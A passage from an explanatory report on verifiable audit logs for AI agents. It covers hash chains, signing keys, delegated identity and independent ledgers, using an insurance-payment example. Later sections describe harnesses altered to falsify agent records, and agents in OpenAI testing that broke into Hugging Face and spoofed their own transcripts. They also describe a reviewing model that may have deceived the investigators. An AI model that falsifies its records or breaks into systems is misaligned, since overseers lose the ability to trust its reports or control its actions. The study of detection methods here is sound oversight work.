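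A timestamp authority can fill that role. Under RFC 3161, an internet specification for trusted timestamps, the vendor sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a signed token that contains the hash and the time. The authority never sees the log. The token shows that the hashed data existed by that time, so the vendor cannot write a new log in month seven and pass it off as older.

The times inside the entries still come from the vendor's clock. The vendor can narrow the uncertainty about when each entry was written by adding each token to the log as a separate entry. Every later hash then depends on that token, so the software must have computed those hashes after the authority issued the token. With hourly tokens, an approval stamped 9:20 would have to appear between the 9:00 and 10:00 tokens. The handler could still have clicked before the software wrote the entry.

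### Keys that change after every entry

Most intruders want to hide events that happened before they broke in. If an intruder takes over the vendor's logging machine and finds a signing key that never changes, they can forge every signature since the last checkpoint. Such a log lacks forward integrity, a property Bellare and Yee defined in 1997. In a log with forward integrity, a break-in does not let anyone forge earlier entries.

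Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, presented a cheap way to achieve this, which they had also described in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. It works as follows:

1. The logging machine starts with a secret key, `A_0`, and a trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy.
2. For each entry, the logging machine computes the chain hash and then a check value that depends on that hash and the current key, `A_j`.
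3. It hashes `A_j` together with a fixed label to get the next key, `A_(j+1)`, and permanently erases `A_j`.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Because the hash function cannot feasibly be reversed, the intruder cannot use that key to compute valid check values for earlier entries. The trusted machine can check the whole log because it can derive every key from `A_0`. The intruder could delete old entries but could not replace them, and the trusted machine would discover the gap the next time the two machines communicated.

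Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge limits to their scheme. After a break-in, the intruder can make the machine record anything, and no cryptography can prevent that. Old keys must also be fully erased, so a forgotten backup that contains one would defeat the scheme. And because the trusted machine shares the secret, it could forge entries itself, so its verification of the log is poor evidence in a dispute to which its owner is a party. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this last problem by separating the ability to write a log from the ability to verify it, so that the public can check entries.

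For the insurer, forward integrity mainly protects against an outside attack on an honest vendor. A dishonest vendor could keep a copy of `A_0`. Crosby and Wallach therefore prefer to assume that the logger is untrustworthy from the start and rely on checkpoints instead. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If the insurer and the vendor did this, neither could rewrite its history without contradicting the other's log.

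### What these protections cost

Several groups have recently measured how long such protections take to run in logs for AI agents. Besides the systems already covered, *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes one in which the service that receives an agent's request issues an encrypted, signed receipt for it, and *CATP* (2026) describes one that issues signed receipts from an agent's local audit log.

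| Source | What the timing covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Adding one chained entry | 0.022 ms |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Encoding, chaining and batching one entry | 0.048 ms |
| *Notarized Agents* | Encrypting, signing and logging one receipt | 0.45 ms |
| Arslan | One complete approval step, including the wait for storage | 5.39 ms |
| *CATP* | Re-verifying the chain, then exporting and signing one entry | 183.6 ms |

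The slowest figure is more than 8,000 times the fastest, mostly because the groups timed different things. Hashing takes almost no time. The protections tested by Bindschaedler and colleagues added about 27 microseconds, not the 48 they present as added time, because plain JSON logging took 20 microseconds in the same test. In Arslan's system, the delay comes mainly from reading the log before each decision, and it rose to a median of 65.9 milliseconds with 256 steps running at once. *CATP* re-verifies the chain for every receipt, so its delay would presumably grow with the log. Even 184 milliseconds is short compared with a typical model call.

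Signing took most of the processing time in Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype, which handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Newer designs sign less often, and Arslan's largest test log has one signature for roughly every 34,000 entries. His software verified all 100 million entries (46 gibibytes) in 254.5 seconds on a laptop.

The developers of these systems took the measurements themselves, largely on artificial workloads. Their detection rates are even less informative than the timings. Nakrani's library caught all 2,000 of the alterations he tried, but as he notes, this follows from the way a hash chain works and only confirms that the code is correct. Arslan's test suite removed pieces from the middle of exported logs and showed 100% detection, yet the verifier accepted a log with its end cut off, a fault he has since fixed.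 An insurer choosing such a product should test it with a truncated log and with an edit to the last entry.

### Whether a public blockchain adds anything

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. Their software publishes one 32-byte hash for every 100 entries. They argue that, unlike signed hashes, public logs and timestamp authorities, the blockchain does not require the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust.

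They estimate that 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which bundles many transactions before settling them on Ethereum. At ten records per claim, a million travel claims would cost about $690,000 or $230. These figures are projected from transactions on a test network, using assumed prices. The group did not measure any alternative without a blockchain, so its comparison with such alternatives is based only on reasoning.

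That reasoning has a weak point, which Bindschaedler and colleagues partly acknowledge. An auditor still has to learn from the operator which blockchain account is genuine. The blockchain holds only hashes, so the operator must keep the entries and provide them. An operator could also delay publishing a checkpoint until it had altered the log, unless someone was watching for late checkpoints.

The insurer and the vendor already have a contract that could name a timestamp authority, so a blockchain would add very little for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues agree that a timestamp authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have settled on one in advance. A blockchain is easier to justify when the agents of two organisations deal with each other without such an agreement, or when a party fears that the authority might close down or collude. Sending each checkpoint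 to two unrelated holders would also reduce the risk of closure or collusion.

### What a valid chain establishes

If the insurer has only the vendor's file, a valid chain shows that the file is internally consistent, but the vendor could have rewritten the entries and recomputed the hashes. If the insurer also has a signed checkpoint from the night of the payment, and the log matches it, the insurer can show a court that nobody has edited the model's output, the approval or the payment order since then, or changed their sequence. The harness could still have recorded something false or skipped an entry before the vendor sealed the log that night.

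## From a signing key to a responsible person

A valid signature on the payment order for the travel claim shows that someone or something used a particular private key to sign "1,840". To trace that key to the claims handler, an adjudicator has to link the key to one running copy of the software, that copy to a known configuration, the configuration to the principal, and the principal to a named person. Cryptography helps mainly with the first of these links.

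| Link | Evidence it needs | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Key to software instance | A register of which instance received the key, and when | Someone copies or steals the key |
| Instance to configuration | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and review gate that match those in force | The provider changes the model but keeps its name |
| Configuration to principal | A permission that names the principal and sets limits | A sub-agent acts, and the log omits who started the task |
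| Principal to person | An individual login, and evidence of who used it | Several people or programs share one account |

### From the key to the deployed software

Many programs identify themselves to each other with a static API key, a fixed secret that works like a password. Anyone who can read the file containing it can act as the vendor's software. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, because they convey no identity and usually stay valid for a long time. In their draft, each agent has exactly one identifier and a credential tied to a private key. The credential must expire and should be short-lived. The language model must have no access to credentials, since an instruction hidden in a letter could cause it to reveal them.

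Early expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it doesn't help anyone identify later which signatures the thief made. If the vendor discovers on Friday that someone copied its key on Monday, every signature made since Monday is in doubt, including the genuine ones.

Reused identifiers can also mislead auditors. Suppose the vendor retired an agent called `claims-agent-07` in May and gave the name to a new one in June. An auditor who investigated the March payment in October might then examine the wrong agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses this for platforms that host many agents per customer by giving each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns.

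Even a correctly identified instance may not be running the configuration that the insurer approved. To test this, Zhao would compare the versions in the run record with those in force at the time. For the model, this comparison is reliable only if the provider always uses the same name for the same version. If the harness requests "extractor-latest", the provider can replace the model without changing the name, and the vendor's signatures will still verify. A dated name such as `extractor-2026-02-15` is better, as long as the provider doesn't change the model behind it. A vendor that runs the model on its own machines can log a hash of the file of model weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A vendor that reaches the model over the internet cannot do this and has to rely on a contract or a signed statement from the provider.

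### From the software to the principal

When one agent passes part of a task to another, the record of who requested it can be lost. Nian and colleagues describe an agent A that delegates to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. If the insurer used one agent to read letters and another to make payments, a log like this would identify the agent that sent the 1,840 euros but not the claim process that requested the payment.

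Knowing the principal matters because the law of agency determines when a principal is responsible for what someone else did on its behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be responsible even for acts it never authorised, if an outsider could reasonably believe that it had. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider it uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents. They cite a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. The insurer would probably also lose if it blamed the vendor's software in a dispute with the traveller. Its contract with the vendor would mostly determine whether it could recover the money from them.

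### From an account to a person

Systems usually record which account performed an action, but an account may have several users. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have bypassed its own logging, an entry may have gone missing, or a person who shared the account may have sent the extra email. Zhao does not identify the sender and suggests that the gateway record which client program sends each message.

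Zhao's formal proofs also assume that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. The handler could dispute this assumption. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logins that resist phishing, such as passkeys, which use a private key on the person's own device. A passkey makes it much harder for an outsider to log in as the handler, but it doesn't stop someone else from using the session if the handler logs in and walks away from the desk. Asking for the passkey again at each large payment would reduce this risk. Staff rotas and records of which computer sent the approval could also help show who gave it.

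The most misleading arrangement is probably an agent that works under its user's own login. If the agent uses that person's password or open browser session, the log contains the name of a real employee who may have done nothing. With a shared account, it is at least obvious that the person is unknown.

### Authenticated delegation

South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation as a way to connect an agent to the person behind it. A service that deals with the agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. They build on two widely used standards: OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give one service limited access to another, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to identify the user. Their design uses three tokens, or signed pieces of data:

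- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider and describes the person, as in an ordinary web login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises this agent to act for this user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, for instance by their hashes. It should also state when it expires or how to revoke it.

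South and colleagues suggest that a sub-agent restate its permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, in a structured form. The user or the first agent would then approve this statement, and the system would log it.

Kasselman and colleagues, whose draft became AIMS, also use OAuth but add no new kind of token. They separate permissions that a user approved from permissions that an agent obtained for itself. In both cases an authorisation server, which should be separate from the agent, issues a grant, a logged permission that specifies what may be done and by whom. The user-approved kind works as follows:

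1. The agent sends the user's browser to the authorisation server.
2. The user logs in there and approves the requested access.
3. The server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.

The token identifies the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in the `sub` field, and the agent never needs the user's password. When an agent obtains a permission for itself, it authenticates with its own credential and no user takes part. The resulting token is good evidence that the organisation's settings allowed the agent to act, but it cannot connect a payment to a handler. Zhao's sample policy therefore requires a grant approved by a signed-in person.

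The two designs produce different evidence about the user. South and colleagues have the user sign the delegation, so an outsider can check it against the user's public key. Under AIMS, the main evidence of approval is the authorisation server's record. If the insurer runs that server and the handler disputes the approval, the handler has to trust the insurer's records, unless someone else holds a checkpoint of them. But personal signing keys have to be issued, protected and replaced for every member of staff, and any key can be stolen.

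### The travel claim under a shared account and under delegation

Suppose six handlers, the vendor's harness and a nightly batch job all reach the insurer's payment system through a shared `claims-service` account. The payment log shows that `claims-service` ordered a payment of 1,840 euros at 9:20. The signature is valid and nobody has altered the entry, but the insurer cannot tell from the log whether a person or a program ordered the payment. It has to check rotas and network records, if it still has them. A handler who approved the payment can deny it without contradicting the log.

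With delegated identity, the payment system would receive an access token with contents like these, here simplified:

```json
{
  "client_id": "claims-agent-07",
  "sub": "handler-0412",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "pay_claim",
  "exp": "2026-03-11T09:30:00Z"
}
```

The insurer can now show that a particular agent made the request under authority delegated from the handler's account. To deny this, the handler would have to explain why the authorisation server recorded a login and an approval.

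| | Shared account | Agent uses the handler's login | Delegated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the payment log | `claims-service` | `handler-0412` | `claims-agent-07` for `handler-0412` |
| Software distinguishable from a person | No | No | Yes |
| Person identified | No | Possibly the wrong one | Yes, if the handler made the login |

The token does not contain the amount, so it would also have permitted a payment of 1,480 euros. It is evidence that the handler let the agent pay claims, but not that the handler approved this sum. A later section covers the further steps needed to bind an approval to the exact payment.

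### What a signer can still dispute

Engineers often describe a valid signature as something the signer cannot deny, but lawyers have objected to this since at least 2000. In *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, McCullagh and Caelli (2000) point out that the apparent signer of a paper document can always repudiate the signature, either as a forgery or as genuine but improperly obtained. In common-law countries, the party relying on the disputed signature must then prove it genuine, which a witness to the signing can help do. They say the technical meaning of non-repudiation either shifts this burden to the alleged signer or removes the right to deny the signature altogether.

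They consider this wrong because verification happens after the signing. It establishes which private key produced the signature, but nobody witnessed who used the key. A malicious program could copy a key from someone's computer, send it away and delete itself, leaving the victim with no evidence to show a court. People signing on paper also control the pen and can see the page, but on a computer they depend on software to sign only the document they intended.

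McCullagh and Caelli conclude that without trustworthy signing equipment, it doesn't work to require signers to prove that a key was stolen or to require the other side to prove who signed, because neither side usually can. Phones and security keys that keep private keys in protected hardware have since weakened the argument from theft. The claims handler's argument, which is about what the signer saw, is as strong as ever.

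Other critics asked what non-repudiation would mean in court. On a cryptography mailing list, Broiles (2001), in *non-repudiation, was Re*, complained that its proponents could not say whether it belonged to contract law, evidence or procedure, or whether it created a presumption or merely permitted an inference. Another participant had replied that it was a commercial and cryptographic concept, linked to chargebacks (reversed card payments) and not to legislation. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) attributes the stronger claim to some engineers and to the marketing staff of companies that sell electronic signatures. Some designers reserved a bit in a digital signature's coding to mark it as non-repudiable.

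A signature changes what each side has to argue, even if the formal burden of proof does not change. If the handler's own key signed the approval, simply denying it is not very convincing. The handler could still claim that someone else used the key, and would want evidence of a lost phone or a login from an unfamiliar place. A handler who claims to have made a mistake admits clicking the button, so the dispute is about whether a careful person would have noticed the wrong figure. The handler's actual defence is that they never saw the two amounts together, which depends on the record of what was on the screen rather than on the key.

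### Horizon and entries made in another person's name

The Post Office Horizon case in the UK is a severe example of courts accepting computer records against the people named in them. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. The subpostmasters who manage local branches entered their transactions in it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

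In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, decided by the High Court in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some entries that Fujitsu inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had made them. The Post Office had previously denied that anyone could alter branch accounts in this way.

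Signing the entries or chaining their hashes would not have solved this problem, because the false attribution would have been protected along with the rest of the data. The subpostmasters needed access to a log that recorded each remote change under the identity of the Fujitsu employee who made it. The travel case would have the same weakness if the vendor's support staff could correct an amount while logged in as the handler.

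Much of the injustice came from subpostmasters' lack of access to evidence. Solicitors Journal reports that evidence to Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and that it did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Post Office later spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2024, the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 convictions.

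Forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture, software that the Post Office used before Horizon, had caused shortfalls. But no court had overturned a conviction based on Capture evidence by February 2026, Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. One campaigner in the House of Lords argued that nobody could expect the convicted subpostmasters to have kept documents for more than 25 years.

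### The presumption that computers work

A rule of evidence made Horizon's records harder to challenge. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer-produced statements out of court unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section, and the Post Office supported the change. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

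According to the lawyer Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, the Law Commission had assumed that most computer errors were either visible to the operator or caused by the operator's own input. Many of Horizon's errors were neither. Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption is rebuttable. To rebut it, however, a defendant needs evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

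The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025. One option would require prosecutors to prove that software worked correctly before a court accepts its output. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports two of the ministry's reservations. The change could slow prosecutions with a lot of digital evidence, and it would not prevent a prosecutor from deliberately withholding evidence, as happened with Horizon.

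In September 2026, the page for the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) was still labelled "Closed call for evidence". The government's website normally changes this label once there is a response, so the ministry had probably not published one by then. The page also dates the call to the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so any reform would probably now be up to its successor.

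Reversing the presumption might not be enough for software that uses AI. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that both section 69 and the present rule are outdated, because criminal justice bodies now use probabilistic models whose outputs are uncertain. Both rules depend on whether the computer was working properly. In the travel case, every component could have worked as designed and the model would still have turned 1,480 euros into 1,840.

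## Checking a log against a record its author did not write

In the travel case, the vendor's harness proposed the payment, sent the order and wrote the log of both. If the harness had recorded a model output of 1,480, or left out a first proposal that the handler rejected, a hash chain would still have sealed the false or partial log. To discover the problem, an auditor needs an independent record, an account of the same events from a party or component that the vendor does not control.

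### Logs that a harness keeps about itself

Few systems seem to have a record that the log's author did not write. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for programming work. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept an append-only log, which the framework itself writes, and one of these adds a checksum that the framework also computes.

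A language model made these judgments by reading each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. Two people rechecked a sample of the audit, but the sample did not include this property. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and could not show whether a company had built its own independent record around a framework.

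Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to aider, a programming assistant, and altering the program to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the program computes its hashes over whatever it writes.

Their result for SWE-agent is more surprising because they ran the program exactly as its developers released it. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of its 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, or one with an argument that SWE-agent did not accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested another. It saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection, so each record looked complete.

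The same design could mislead the insurer. If the model had proposed payments of 1,480 and 1,840 euros in one reply, and the harness had asked it to choose, the log might contain only the second figure. An auditor could not tell from the log that the model had also proposed 1,480 euros, the correct amount.

Gaps like this seem to be more common in some systems than in others. Among 365 records that the researchers had not altered, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

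### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a doctored log. They had five harnesses run fourteen programming tasks, then gave the resulting records to three language models, one record at a time, along with the output of the failing test and the final change to the code.

The models named the fault in the software in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. Five human volunteers, deciding by majority, named it in 11 of the 14 tasks. Human graders were stricter than the models that scored the answers, so the tested models' rates may be somewhat too high.

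The readers did much worse at noticing changes to the record. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records, removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. They refined their method until a strong model given both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance, so the results apply to careful forgeries.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
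|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the altered records. Gemini caught more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five of the unaltered ones. An insurer that acted on Gemini's results would spend much of its time investigating unaltered records.

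Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest records more often than incomplete ones. Both models were better at detecting invented sentences, and Claude flagged all 14. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An auditor with no reason to suspect a log might likewise repeat its false entries.

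The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The share they labelled corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found, even though that check was lenient and accepted any tool output that the harness itself had recorded.

### A ledger outside the harness

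Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second record, separate from the harness's own log, instead of analyzing that log more closely. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded events at both points. A proxy logged every message between the harness and the model, and another component logged the programs that started and the files that changed. The harness could not write to this second record. In the main test, the network also blocked every route except the one through the proxy.

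A script then looks for entries that appear in only one of the ledger and the harness's record. An entry missing from the record suggests that the harness omitted it, and an entry missing from the ledger suggests that the harness invented or rewrote it. The script needs a short set of rules for each log format, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

The researchers fixed all the rules for the main test before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found gaps in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent had actually dropped tool calls.

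In an earlier test on five log formats, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but under the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. These false alarms fell to one after the researchers had read the records and added more exemptions. An insurer that applied the method to its vendor's log format should probably expect a similar period of false alarms.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but all 35 entries that copied a genuine sentence from the record passed. A one-line change that lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record stopped all 50 attempts in the second round. The same precaution makes sense for payments, because one bank transfer should never account for two log entries.

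Another experiment showed why recording at two points matters. A modified harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before the model received it. The model then worked from the false result, so the ledger of its messages contained it too. The ledger of programs recorded the test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

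The proxy does not record a run's last tool output in the ledger, because that output never goes back to the model. The exit code is the only check on it. The comparison also does not check the harness's prompts for invented text. Whoever operates the ledger could falsify it, so the researchers compared theirs with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the main test. Every copy matched byte for byte.

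The study covers five harnesses, one operator and programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so its detection rates may not apply to insurance claims. It also does not show how well a person could find alterations using the ledger, because the researchers tested only the script on that task. The case for a second writer depends less on these numbers, since part of it follows from logic alone.

### What makes a claim checkable

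Zhao sets out that logic. An organisation might state that "a person approves every external email", but an auditor cannot test this until someone specifies what it covers. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things in advance. If the vendor claimed that a person approves every payment, they might be:

- the policy and its version, for example "payment rule 3, under which a handler must approve the amount and the receiving account beforehand"
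- the actions and period, such as all payments that the harness ordered in March 2026
- the records needed and who writes them, here the vendor's log, the insurer's approval log and the bank's statement, all of which the auditor must be able to obtain
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The structure comes from a professional standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Under that standard, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before accepting an engagement. Agreeing on the rule first also makes it harder for either side to argue later that a missing record should count in its favour.

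Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish that one action in its scope broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period. A claim is supported if there is evidence that the records capture every action in scope and each action complies. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

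The earlier example of the extra email shows how the verdicts work. The mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four emails for March, but the agent's signed log lists three. The firm's policy requires a human-approved grant each time the agent emails an attachment outside the firm.

The authorisation server has no grant for the fourth email, which looks like a breach. But people can use the same account, and the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. The verdict on the fourth email is therefore undecidable. If the gateway had recorded which program sent it, two outcomes would be possible:

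- If the agent sent the email and the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March.
- If a person sent it, the email is outside the claim, and the auditor still has to establish that the gateway's log is complete and that the other three emails comply.

Without the gateway, the auditor would have had three properly signed entries and no reason to look for a fourth.

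Zhao uses a similar case to prove that a party's own records can never support a claim of completeness. In one history, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends email c without a grant and does not log it. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so only "undecidable" is safe. Signatures do not change this, because they cover the same entries in both histories. A checkpoint held by an outsider does not change it either.

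The proof assumes that the independent writer records accurately and that the audited party cannot alter that writer's records. It also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, although a harness can do both. Dropping this last assumption would make a party's own log even weaker evidence, and would make "contradicted" verdicts less reliable where they rest on that party's entries.

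An independent record is necessary under these conditions, but not sufficient. An agent that could reach a webmail site could bypass the mail gateway, and the gateway's log could not support the claim either. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real audits. A later section covers a further condition, on what an approval must cover.

### Where the second record can come from

Most organisations already have some records that the agent's operator did not write. In the travel case, several parties could supply one.

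| Who writes it | What it could confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, and the reply with 1840 | What the harness did with the reply |
| Gateway run by the insurer | Each request that passed through it | Requests that took another route |
| Authorisation server | Permissions and approvals | Actions that never asked for permission |
| Insurer's payment system | The order and the account that sent it | Proposals that the handler rejected |
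| Bank | The transfer of 1,840 euros | Who approved it and why |

Whether a record is independent depends on who is in dispute. The vendor does not control the insurer's payment system, so that system's record is useful in a dispute with the vendor. If the traveller accused the insurer of paying too little, she would have no reason to trust that system and would want the bank's record instead.

The model provider's copy would be the most useful one against a vendor that had edited the model's output, but the provider may have deleted it by the time anyone complains. The insurer also needs a way to find the right call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies by call identifier, so a contract could require the vendor to log these identifiers and to request the copies as soon as a dispute begins.

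Auditors have long compared two records in both directions. Working from the log to the bank statement tests whether the recorded payments happened, which auditors call occurrence. Working from the statement to the log tests whether every payment was logged, which they call completeness. Matching totals are not sufficient for either test. If the log contains 200 payment orders for a day and the bank shows 200 transfers, the bank could still have refused one logged order and the harness could have sent one payment without logging it. The insurer has to match each transfer to one log entry by reference number, amount and receiving account. It then has to explain any unmatched items, which will often be payments that cleared the next morning.

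Comparing the log with the bank's record would not reveal the error in the disputed payment, because both show 1,840 euros. To find it, someone would have to compare either record with the letter. If the vendor had changed the model's output to 1480 in its log, comparing that entry with the provider's copy would reveal the change.

A second record also has drawbacks. In the *Hearsay* tests, the ledger had to hold slightly more data than the records it checked, and in practice took up 2.78 times as much space. A full copy would also put the traveller's letter in one more system. Zhao recommends that guidance call for each deployment to have a named second writer for every class of consequential action and a routine comparison of the two records. The second record should contain only the fields the decision rule needs. For payments, the reference, amount, account and time would probably be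 enough.

### Receipts from the service that receives the request

A bank statement is a convenient check because banks produce them anyway. Many other services that agents use, such as databases and booking systems, give their customers nothing comparable. *Notarized Agents* proposes that these services sign a receipt for every request they handle. Its protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the public encryption key of its owner, the person or organisation for which it acts. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
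2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and publishes it in a public log.
4. The owner finds the receipts by searching for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

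A vendor that controlled the agent and its harness could not forge such a receipt, because it would not have the service's signing key. The insurer could compare the receipts with the vendor's log, but to confirm an amount it would also need the original request, or a good guess at it, because a receipt contains only a hash of the input.

Missing receipts are harder to interpret because an agent that calls no participating service leaves none, and the owner cannot tell it from an agent that did nothing. The public log could also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. *Notarized Agents* suggests that owners download the whole log or have services publish in several logs, but its first version guarantees neither. A service that colluded with the vendor could sign false receipts, although other services involved in the same task might then lack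 matching ones.

The larger obstacle is adoption, which *Notarized Agents* puts at zero in 2026. A service would have to do the work of issuing receipts, while the benefit would go mainly to the people whose agents use it. Issuing receipts takes negligible computing power, so the added load alone probably does not explain the lack of interest. Large customers could make receipts a condition of their contracts. An insurer could ask this of its vendor's suppliers, but it would have little influence over a public website that an agent happens to visit.

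### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

Records are difficult to verify when one company holds nearly all of them, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence METR received.

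The investigators had two main sources, both supplied by OpenAI. One was a copy of the message board, where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files in the cache of a software repository. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

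To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that they captured slightly over 90% of that activity. This reconciliation ran only from the board to the transcripts, and the two records were produced in different ways but held by the same custodian. It could not measure activity that left no message on the board, and the investigators found that some agents had also communicated elsewhere.

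Some transcripts were also false. The agents had learned to replace part of the system that ran their tool calls, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' tampering was enough to make these entries wrong, even if OpenAI falsified nothing. A log of the programs that actually ran might have exposed the substitutions, if the agents had no access to it.

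The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in its reading that took some time to notice, and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception by the model.

Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion, which OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the same date. The two companies did not compare their evidence at first. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

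### Access to the Medicare portal

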